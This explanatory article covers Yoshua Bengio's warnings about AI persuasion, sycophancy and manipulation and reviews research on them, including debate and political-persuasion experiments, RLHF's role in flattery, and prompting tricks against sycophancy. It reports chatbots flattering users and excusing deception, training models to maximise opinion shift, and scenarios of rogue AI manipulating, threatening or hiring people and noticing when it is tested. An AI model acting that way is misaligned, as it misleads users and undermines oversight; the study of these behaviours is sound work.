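# Yoshua Bengio on AI persuasion, sycophancy and manipulation of users

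## Who is Yoshua Bengio, and when did he begin to warn about chatbots' influence on people?

Yoshua Bengio, born in Paris in 1964, is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and other modern chatbots. Since 2023 he has spent much of his time warning about where it may lead. His best-known warnings concern catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control. He has also warned that chatbots can sway their users' opinions, flatter them and draw them into emotional attachment.

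### A career in neural networks

Bengio came across neural networks around 1985, as a master's student. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections, example by example, until the outputs are right, so nobody has to write the program's rules by hand. A deep network stacks the units in layers. In one that recognises pictures, the early layers detect edges and the last ones detect whole objects. By the late 1990s most researchers had lost interest in neural networks, but Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on them. From about 2010 neural networks began to outperform other methods, first at speech recognition and then at identifying objects in photographs.

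Chatbots build directly on some of his own work. Around the turn of the century he built early neural networks that modelled text by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. In 2014 he, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho published a translation system that calculated how much each word of the original mattered for each word it produced. Today's language models depend on this mechanism, called attention. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Bengio, Hinton and LeCun its 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. In its announcement, ACM (2019) credited them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".

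In 1993 Bengio founded what is now Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, which had about 1,000 students and researchers by 2022. He was its scientific director until 2025 and remains its scientific adviser. In November 2023 the British government chose him to lead what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and the next in 2026. According to Bengio's website, more than 100 independent experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated them, so its judgements are not his alone.

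On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montréal with a technical team of just over 15 people. LawZero (2025) said it was set up as a non-profit to protect it from market and government pressures. Its main project is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate what is true and would not try to please people or pursue goals.

### The objection to advertising

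Bengio's unease about machines that influence people predates chatbots. Around 2012, technology companies were beginning to hire the leading deep-learning researchers. Hinton went to Google and LeCun to Facebook, but Bengio stayed in academia. He said in December 2025 that this was partly because personalised advertising looked to him like manipulation.

That is a recollection from some thirteen years after the event, and Bengio did not mention advertising in an earlier version of the story. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, Martin Ford asked him why he alone among the field's key people had remained entirely in academia. Bengio answered that he valued the freedom to work for the common good and enjoyed working with students. He also wanted to stay in Montréal, and a job in industry then meant moving to California or New York.

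Later in the same conversation, though, when Ford asked what else people should worry about, Bengio said that using AI to influence people, in advertising or elsewhere, was dangerous for democracy and in some ways morally wrong. He pointed to Canadian bans on advertising to children, which exist because children's minds are easy to manipulate, and added that everyone is vulnerable to some degree, or advertising would not work. His objection is therefore well documented by 2018, but the only evidence that it influenced him in 2012 is his own word. He was not objecting to business as such, since in 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a Montréal company that turned research into commercial products.

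On 30 April 2019, the year after the interview with Ford, Bengio told the House of Commons of Canada's *Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2019) that a company with information about a particular person can fit its message to that person, and so has much more influence than older advertising had. He worried about political campaigns, messages that change people's behaviour in ways that harm their health, and social networks where somebody pays to push people towards views that may not be in their interest.

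Bengio's other major worry, runaway superintelligence, came later than his concern about manipulation. In 2018 he told Ford that such scenarios were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", and a distraction from problems such as autonomous weapons and political advertising. He changed his mind about those scenarios in 2023.

### The warning of April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He gave his reasons in an April blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. In that test, which the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a human.

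Bengio thought that machines had now crossed this line. They could converse and pretend to be human, and people could misuse that ability for political ends. He considered the manipulation of public opinion, especially through disinformation, an easy risk to predict in the short and medium term. The risk of systems doing harm despite their programmers' intentions was longer-term and less certain, but he wanted researchers to study both. He also wrote that it would be technically wrong to suppose that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. The likely danger was what people might do with such tools, out of malice or because they did not understand the consequences.

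In this view, the chatbot is a tool that someone uses to influence people deliberately, much like targeted advertising in 2019. Bengio's later warnings about flattery don't depend on anyone intending to mislead users. Understanding how a chatbot could come to mislead them unintentionally requires a rough idea of how companies make chatbots.

### How developers train a chatbot

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described the two stages of training for general readers. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised. It repeatedly predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training procedure corrects it each time. The resulting system has encyclopaedic knowledge but no settled way of using it, so it can continue a crank's pamphlet as fluently as a textbook.

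The second stage is reinforcement learning, which Bengio likens to the training of animals. Each of the model's outputs receives a score, and the procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores come from problems with checkable answers, some from tasks that the model carries out with software tools, and others from people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters judge the model's answers and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The chatbot is then trained on the second model's scores, because no company could pay people to read every attempt. Nobody writes down what a good answer is, so whatever the raters tend to approve of becomes more common, regardless of their reasons.

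Bengio explains flattery in chatbots as a result of training, in which text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. For example, a rater might compare two replies to a business plan, one pointing out that the costs exceed the revenue and the other praising the plan's ambition and proposing a name for the company. If raters pick the second kind of reply a little more often than they should, many thousands of such choices will push the model towards praise, although no engineer asked for it. Bengio adds that after training, the system keeps behaving with ordinary users as if rewards were still coming.

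Researchers call this kind of failure misalignment, a gap between what people intend an AI system to do and what it actually pursues. ("Pursues" is shorthand here. Bengio compares it to saying that a plant seeks sunlight, and makes no claim about consciousness.) He had explained the idea three years earlier in the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he gave to a United States Senate subcommittee. There he argued that setting a goal for an AI system is very much like writing a contract. A company that hires another to deliver a result cannot list every circumstance that might arise, so the contract has gaps, and the hired company can follow its letter but not its spirit.

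Hiring a more capable contractor doesn't solve the problem, because the contractor may understand what the client wanted, still deliver only what the contract requires, and be better at finding the gaps. Bengio therefore treats competence and goals as separate, and expects mistakes in an AI's goals to become more harmful as its competence grows. For a chatbot, the letter of the contract is to produce answers that raters approve of, which flattery achieves, and the spirit is to be useful and truthful.

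The comparison is imperfect because a contractor has its own interests before it signs a contract, while a language model has only what its training gave it, including the habits of the people whose writing it imitated. This difference puts more of the responsibility on the developers, where Bengio also places it. He wrote in 2026 that such behaviour results from the path the companies have chosen, and that a different way of training could correct it.

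Bengio's examples of misaligned chatbots have changed since 2023, when he told senators that misalignment was already causing harm and mentioned a chatbot that had insulted a user. In 2026, the first example on his list was a chatbot that flattered users.

### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

Sycophancy is the technical name for that flattery, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of giving accurate answers or honest criticism. For example, a chatbot might call a student's muddled essay brilliant.

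Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. If a chatbot gives a hesitant parent sound figures on a vaccine's safety, and the parent then books the appointment, it has persuaded them, and most people would say it did so fairly.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, often against their interests. A shopping assistant might detect that a customer is worried about her heart and invent a shortage to sell her supplements. This is close to what Bengio meant in 2019 when he spoke of advertising and health.

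Sycophancy moves a chatbot's answers towards the user's view, whereas persuasion changes the user's view. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a chatbot saying agreeable things and a user who comes away satisfied. A chatbot that only flattered would agree with both a socialist and a conservative, and neither would change their vote. An experiment in which chatbots change voters' minds is therefore no evidence of sycophancy, and a chatbot's praise for bad essays is weak evidence of how persuasive it is.

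Bengio noted in 2026 that a flattering model reinforces the mistaken beliefs and strong feelings that users already have. Flattery can also be used to manipulate people, if a company uses it to sell them something or keep them talking.

### When each warning appeared

The main occasions, by date, are these:

- 2018: the interview with Ford, on AI in advertising.
- 30 April 2019: the parliamentary committee in Ottawa, on targeted messages.
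- April 2023: the blog post, on machines that pass for human and their political misuse.
- 18 May 2023: an interview with the *Financial Times* on democracy and truth, which Bove (2023) reported in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race*.
- 24 May 2023: a conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in Montréal, on propaganda tailored to the individual voter, the subject of Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*.
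- 25 July 2023: the testimony to the Senate subcommittee, on misalignment and loss of control.
- 26 September 2024: a second appearance before the Ottawa committee, this time on disinformation, where the transcript at openparliament.ca has him speaking of "using bots for persuasion".
- 2025: an article with Eric Elmoznino on the illusion of consciousness in machines, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses alongside people's emotional relations with chatbots.
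- December 2025: interview remarks on sycophancy, among them the story of passing off his own ideas to a chatbot as a colleague's, and on emotional attachment.
- 11 September 2026: the blog post on misbehaving AI agents, with its account of why approval breeds flattery.

Sycophancy and attachment are late themes in Bengio's warnings, with little sign of either before 2025. His April 2023 post mentions neither, and nor do his remarks in Montréal that May, as Mila reported them. His observation in Senate testimony that ChatGPT "can feel human to many of us" came close to the subject of attachment, but his point was about the speed of progress. Even LawZero's launch statement of June 2025, which lists deception, self-preservation and goal misalignment as faults of current systems, does not mention flattery. Bengio speaks in public so often that an earlier passing remark on either subject would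 not be surprising.

Bengio warned about manipulation from the start, but his view of who does it has changed. In 2018 he was concerned about advertisers, and in the spring of 2023 about propagandists using language models. That July he asked the senators whether a superhuman AI might one day manipulate elections by itself. His later warnings are about flattering chatbots, ordinary products already on sale that can mislead people without anyone having planned it.

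## Is AI becoming better than people at changing minds, as Bengio says?

In an interview that CEOInterviews' *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026) dates to 4 June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Bengio whether AI's potential benefits outweigh its potential harms. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI persuasion* quotes part of his answer, that studies show AI "getting better than people at persuasion". He said that if someone used that skill to change political opinions, it would be like shaking the foundations of democracy.

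Bengio claims both that AI can change people's minds and that it does so better than people do. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the evidence for the second is much thinner. How much this difference matters depends on which danger he has in mind, because he has cited AI persuasion in two separate arguments since 2023.

### Swaying voters

The more familiar argument is that a party, a government or a rich individual could use chatbots to sway voters. Bengio raised this danger in a blog post in April 2023. That September, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he asked readers to imagine armies of AI "trolls" on social media. Each troll would learn about its target from that person's online presence, then start a conversation to shift their political opinions or entice them to do something. Human propagandists can do this too, but each can hold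 only a few conversations at once.

In a 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio called it a "red flag" that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had found GPT-4 more persuasive than ordinary people when it had the Facebook pages of the person it was trying to persuade. He asked what would happen if somebody trained such a system further, on millions of interactions, until it was really efficient at changing our minds about anything. He was arguing against publishing the code and parameters of the most powerful systems, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

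### Acting through people

Bengio also argues that a rogue AI, one that has escaped human control, could wreak havoc without a robotic body by manipulating people's minds. He made this argument in the 2023 post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, replying to an old objection that a program without a body can't do harm in the physical world. He credited Harari with the observation that systems that master language may soon manipulate people better than the more primitive AI behind social media.

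He developed the point that June in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which lists persuasion and manipulation, along with hacking and strategic reasoning, among the skills that would make a superhuman AI dangerous. In response to the proposal to cut such a system off from the internet, Bengio wrote that its operators would still have to exchange messages with it and could be influenced. An AI could also pay people, and he thought organised criminals would probably carry out a well-paid job without knowing that the client was a machine.

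A month later Bengio raised much the same possibilities in a series of questions to the Senate subcommittee. He asked whether anyone could rule out that a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account would earn money by fraud, then influence people or hire them. He made the argument again in October 2025, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that AI "could influence people through persuasion, through threats, through manipulation of public opinion". According to Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*, his example of AI getting things done through people was helping a terrorist to build a virus. This is an odd example, because a terrorist who wants a virus needs expertise and doesn't have to be persuaded.

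The two arguments involve different abilities. Swaying an election means influencing many people, though perhaps only slightly. To get a door unlocked, an AI would have to persuade only one person, but to do something serious, possibly against their own interests. The AI doesn't have to be better than a human persuader in either case. A chatbot that was only as persuasive as a human campaigner could still matter politically if it held a million conversations at once, and an escaped AI could look for the people who are easiest to influence. Bengio noted in the FAQ that some people are very suggestible.

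### GPT-4 against human debaters

The EPFL experiment first appeared in March 2024 as *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), with 820 participants. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), has 900, all paid volunteers in the United States. Each first answered a short survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers then assigned them a topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Participants debated in writing for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Only some opponents, human and GPT-4 alike, could see the survey answers. Before and after the debate, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.

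When GPT-4 had the survey answers, it raised the odds that people would agree more with its side by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. This is a smaller effect than it sounds, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, or a chance of about 44%. An 81% rise in the probability itself would give 54%.

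The table applies the same sum to all the results. The last column assumes the 30% starting point, which is only an illustration.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | Chance, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with survey answers | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 44% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 34% |
| Human with survey answers | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 27% |

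Only the first result is statistically significant. Without personal information, GPT-4 and the human debaters could not be distinguished statistically. Salvi and colleagues also report that, excluding ties, GPT-4 with the survey answers was more persuasive than its human opponent 64.4% of the time. This is the 81% figure expressed differently (1.812 divided by 2.812), and 50% would mean equal skill.

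The experiment does not establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that it did, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* (2026) for an error in their direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the survey answers. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The correction does not change the result of the comparison with ordinary human debaters.

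Bengio's 2024 summary was wrong about the Facebook pages. GPT-4 saw six survey answers, and the published paper mentions Facebook likes only as data other systems had used to infer people's traits. The mistake makes the experiment sound closer to the trolls he describes than it was, though it is arguably more worrying that GPT-4 persuaded better than people with so little information.

The human opponents were also not very good. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, debates tended to push people further towards the side they had been told to argue, so the typical human debater left their opponent agreeing with them less. The human opponents were anonymous strangers with three or four minutes for each stage, often defending a position they didn't hold. GPT-4 with personal information still did better than the opponents who agreed with their assigned side, but that sample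 was small. The researchers did not test professional campaigners or competitive debaters. Bengio's 2024 phrase, "ordinary humans", was therefore accurate, but by the Bloomberg interview he had broadened it to "people".

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Salvi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found text by language models at least as persuasive as text by humans, and often more so. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes a set of tests in which only one task compared models with people, and the models did significantly worse on it. It also covers a well-known experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was large compared with other attempts, most of which fail, but this experiment also didn't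 test how well humans would do in the same conversations.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how far chatbots shift people's political views, and why. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no such conversation.

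On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position, and moved those who initially disagreed 15.2 points. These figures are average movements along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

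The experiments also come close to answering Bengio's 2024 question about training a chatbot on many conversations to change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. This resembles RLHF, except that the second model predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

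This added 2.3 points on average for two freely downloadable Llama models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier dialogues did not make them measurably more persuasive. Bengio was right that people can retrain an open model to be more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues also conclude that unscrupulous users could do this. The gain was modest, but they used tens of thousands of conversations, while Bengio had imagined millions.

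How a company trains a model after pretraining can matter more than the model's size. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in pretraining would make a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training, using methods that outsiders cannot inspect. Newer or larger models are therefore not necessarily more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which researchers believe are considerably larger.

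Giving the models personal information helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party affiliation. This made the models more persuasive by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Earlier experiments with written messages had produced conflicting results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to a person's psychological profile were more influential than general ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stood by their finding that tailoring political messages to people's demographic traits had not helped, but expected that later models or other methods might do better. Most of these results are consistent with personalization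 having a small benefit.

This suggests that Bengio's trolls would gain more from talking to their targets than from studying them. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The experiments don't fully test his scenario, though, because no one gave the models years of a person's posts to work from.

The researchers compared eight sets of instructions for the model, and telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best. That instruction shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some of the other instructions were based on established campaign techniques such as deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and trades personal stories. Deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. With the fact-based instruction,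 the March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation.

An automated check, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims across all the experiments as accurate. For that version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the fact-based instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30% were inaccurate, or six to seven errors in a chat of several minutes.

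The errors do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The falsehoods look like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. The case is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation, because much of the influence came from facts and argument, yet people also left the conversation misinformed. This influence also differs from the emotional hold over people that Bengio described in the FAQ.

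Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare AI with human persuaders. They suggest that AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders because no person can produce as much information as quickly, but this is a prediction.

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments on persuasion about election candidates rather than policy issues. A conversation with an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a 2026 paper, notes that the effects were larger than those typical of conventional video advertising. Shifting preferences between candidates is closer to what Bengio fears than shifting opinions on school uniforms. But political advertisements generally move voters very little, so outperforming them does not show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a good canvasser.

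### Would it work on real voters?

Sceptics can accept all these numbers and still doubt that chatbots will swing elections. The participants were paid and knew they were in a study. Salvi and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, because arguments on social media do not follow timed stages and the people in them are often not anonymous. In their experiment, the AI's advantage over human debaters was no longer statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest, which tend to be the ones that matter in elections.

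Opinions also drift back over time. A month after the first British experiment, the researchers contacted participants again and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. A shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four. Most of the effect had gone, but four points is still a lot for a single conversation of about nine minutes, and a campaign could time its conversations for the last week before a vote.

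Getting people into the conversation may be the greater difficulty. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could be the most important limit on AI persuasion, since chatbots work best in long, information-rich exchanges and most people have little appetite for discussing politics with a machine. Their own results partly counter this concern, because participants continued for seven turns on average when they could have stopped after two and still been paid. But these people had already agreed to take a survey, and a campaign can't expect that of undecided voters.

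Bengio's trolls would get round this by approaching people on social media, where a target might not realise they are talking to a machine. Influence also doesn't require a campaign, since people already ask chatbots about politics. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes an experiment in which the models' only instructions were to discuss candidates' policies without arguing for either side. The review concludes that biases in a model's answers could become entrenched in its users. Whoever trains a popular chatbot could then influence voters without seeking them out, and might not intend to.

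Bengio's proposed defence is to stop machines from passing as people. In the FAQ he called for a ban on counterfeit human identities as severe as the ban on counterfeit money, and he told the Senate subcommittee that users should be able to see when content comes from an AI. Labels would expose AI trolls but might not make them less persuasive. In the EPFL experiment, about three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 guessed correctly that it was a machine, and people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its view than those who believed it was a human. Salvi and colleagues point out that the causation could be reversed, because people may have taken a well-made argument as a sign of AI.

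### From opinions to actions

These experiments are much less useful for judging Bengio's second argument. They measured what people said they believed, mostly about public policy. A nine-point shift in someone's view on rail fares doesn't show that they could be talked into handing over a password. Averages are also the wrong measure for an AI that needs only one accomplice, because it could fail to persuade almost everyone and still succeed. It could also offer money to people it couldn't persuade by argument.

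The argument also depends on an AI having a reason to manipulate people. In the 2024 post, Bengio suggested that it might do so as a step towards some other goal, because control over its surroundings, whether by persuasion, deception or hacking, is useful for almost any goal. He sees growing evidence for this part of the argument. Before the launch of the second International AI Safety Report, he told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's examples were early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. These signs bear on whether an AI might try to use people, which is a separate question from whether people would do as it asked. A survey about politics is not enough to settle the second question.

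## Why does Bengio tell chatbots that his ideas are a colleague's, and does it work?

Bengio told the interview podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, in an episode released on 18 December 2025, that he had asked a chatbot about his own research ideas and found the answers useless because they were always complimentary. So he started lying to it, saying that an idea came from a colleague or that he was reviewing somebody's proposal, and the answers became franker.

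"If it knows it's me, it wants to please me," Bengio explained, as quoted in *'It is sycophantic, it's going to lie,' said AI godfather Yoshua Bengio* (Panda, 2025). On his account, the chatbot still wants to please him when he presents an idea as a colleague's, but it does so by listing the idea's faults, because that is what someone reviewing another person's proposal wants.

Bengio named no model and reported no measurements. The newsletter Silicon Valley Girl passed on the same tip from another interview, and its writer tried it that day and was amazed by the difference, but that is also an anecdote. Other people had already thought of the idea. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some ChatGPT users in the sample had pretended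 to be a different person to see whether the answer changed. Another, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, had deliberately given it weak business ideas and reported that it backed them all.

### The Reddit study in the press reports

Panda's article also cites a study that Bengio does not mention in the interview. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford gave chatbots posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. According to the article, the AI was wrong 42% of the time.

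The figure is the share of cases in which the models approved of behaviour that the forum's readers had condemned, not an error rate for all posts, as that wording suggests. In one example, someone had pretended to be broke and unemployed in front of a girlfriend of two years. GPT-4o's reply found no fault and attributed the deception to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

The study, which introduced a test called ELEPHANT, concerns people's conduct, not the quality of their work, and it compares models' answers with the opinion of a crowd of strangers. A model that was lenient with everyone would do just as badly as one that flattered the user. One way to tell leniency from flattery is to have the other party tell the story, which is close to what Bengio did with his ideas. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,400 requests for relationship advice.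 The advice from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash depended on whose side the model had heard, and the gap widened as the conversation went on.

### How approval turns into flattery

Bengio blames this sycophancy on RLHF, which trains chatbots by rewarding answers that people approve of. A simple calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot responds to research proposals with praise half the time and with an honest list of problems the other half. Raters compare the two kinds of reply and choose praise 55 times out of 100. The model that predicts their choices gives each kind of reply a score. In the usual method, praise scores higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

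The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well. In the standard mathematical description, this multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.2k), where k is how hard they push for high scores. If k is 10, the odds go from even to about 7.4 to 1, and the chatbot praises 88% of proposals. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the proposals are any good.

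*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal proof by Shapira and others that this kind of training amplifies sycophancy when replies that endorse the user's beliefs tend to get higher rewards. There is evidence that they do. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Cheng (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that participants rated the flattering replies as better.

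The developers wanted chatbots to give useful comments but rewarded approval as a proxy, so the chatbots learned to give praise, which is why Bengio calls sycophancy "a real example of misalignment". In his September 2026 post, he calls pleasing raters a vague goal, because a model can do it by flattering them, deceiving them or withholding information. He also argues that larger models trained for longer are better at finding whatever earns the reward.

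The evidence is mixed on whether flattery gets worse as models grow. Early work by Perez and others, summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. But Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein tested 14 freely downloadable models on factual questions in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), and found that the larger ones were better at resisting a user's wrong opinion.

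Approval training is not the whole cause either. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models from early training to release, using 741 snapshots. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model changed sides. Most of the models already gave way before the later stages of training began. Those stages then raised or lowered the rate of switching, typically by about 11 percentage points. In one model, the rate had jumped much earlier, when the developers added examples of instructions to the training text.

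This suggests that changing the reward would not remove every form of sycophancy. It doesn't refute Bengio's explanation, because giving way in an argument is different from praising weak work.

### Is "lie" the right word?

"It is sycophantic, it's going to lie," Bengio said on the podcast. Lying ordinarily means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. In his September 2026 post, Bengio uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand, without implying conscious intent. If he uses "lie" the same way, he means only that training has made the chatbot more likely to give a false but welcome answer than a true one.

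There is a case for saying that chatbots lie. The programmer Simon Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argued that warning the public matters more than getting the linguistics right. But the word also suggests that the chatbot is holding back a frank opinion. Bengio thinks this may often be so, because a model can represent the truth internally and still produce what some human character would say. Seo and colleagues leave open whether a model that yields to a user's opinion still represents the right answer internally. Bengio is certainly lying when he tells a chatbot that his idea is a colleague's, but "flatter" is the safer verb for a chatbot's praise of a mediocre research idea.

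### Four ways to ask

Imagine a plan to test a drug on twelve patients with no comparison group. There are at least four ways to ask a chatbot about it:

| | Neutral request | Request for faults |
|---|---|---|
| **My idea** | "Here is my plan for a drug trial. What do you think?" | "Here is my plan for a drug trial. What is wrong with it?" |
| **A colleague's idea** | "Here is a colleague's plan for a drug trial. What do you think?" | "Here is a colleague's plan for a drug trial. What is wrong with it?" |

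Bengio's trick moves his prompt from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Even if he never explicitly asks the chatbot to point out faults, saying that he is reviewing a proposal implies that he wants it to.

Bengio's story cannot show whether the chatbot became more critical because he said the idea was a colleague's or because he asked what was wrong with it. Suppose it names one fault when he asks neutrally about his own idea, and four when he asks what is wrong with a colleague's. If it also names four when he asks what is wrong with his own, then asking for faults was enough and he had no need to lie. If it names four when he asks neutrally about a colleague's idea, then saying it was a colleague's was enough. Bengio would have seen the same improvement in both cases.

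### Does it matter whose idea it is?

Sharma and colleagues tested this part of the trick on five AI assistants. They asked for feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and varied what the user said about the work. The assistants gave more favourable feedback when users said the work was their own. Those assistants are now several generations old, but the result supports Bengio's hunch that authorship matters.

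One test in the more recent *Syco-bench* measures how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt credits it to the user rather than to someone else. Models differed substantially, and their results were only weakly related to those on the benchmark's other tests, such as whether a model takes the user's side against a friend. A model that is fair about authorship may therefore still flatter in other ways.

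Dubois and colleagues tested whether a slightly different technique, putting an opinion in the third person, reduces sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of varying confidence. Some began with "I believe" and others with "the user believes". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the statements, and two AI graders scored the responses for sycophancy.

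Rewriting "I" statements in the third person reduced sycophancy only a little, from 1.42 to 1.19 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic reduced it to 0.73, a drop about three times as large. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had also examined the switch from first to third person, using a professor of computer science as the person with the opinion.

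Crediting a view to somebody else can introduce a new bias. In experiments by Seo and colleagues, the models answered about 57% of factual questions correctly when the prompt included no opinion. When the prompt said that an expert in the field had given a particular wrong answer, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. If a user makes the imaginary colleague sound too distinguished, the chatbot may defer to the colleague instead of flattering the user.

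### Does it help to ask for criticism?

Dubois and colleagues found the biggest effect from phrasing a prompt as a question instead of a statement. Answers to plain questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to statements of the same claim scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. By this evidence, "Would this trial show whether the drug works?" is a better prompt than "I'm convinced this trial will show that the drug works", regardless of who designed the trial.

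Direct instructions are less dependable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested two instructions on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and measured how positive its feedback was on arguments, poems and mathematics. The average score fell from 49.4 to 25.3 with the first instruction and to 34.9 with the second, which made no difference for poems.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" helped some models a little but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. They asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added hints about which answer the user expected. A longer prompt, which asked the model to consider what it would answer if the user had hinted the opposite, brought sycophancy close to zero in most models.

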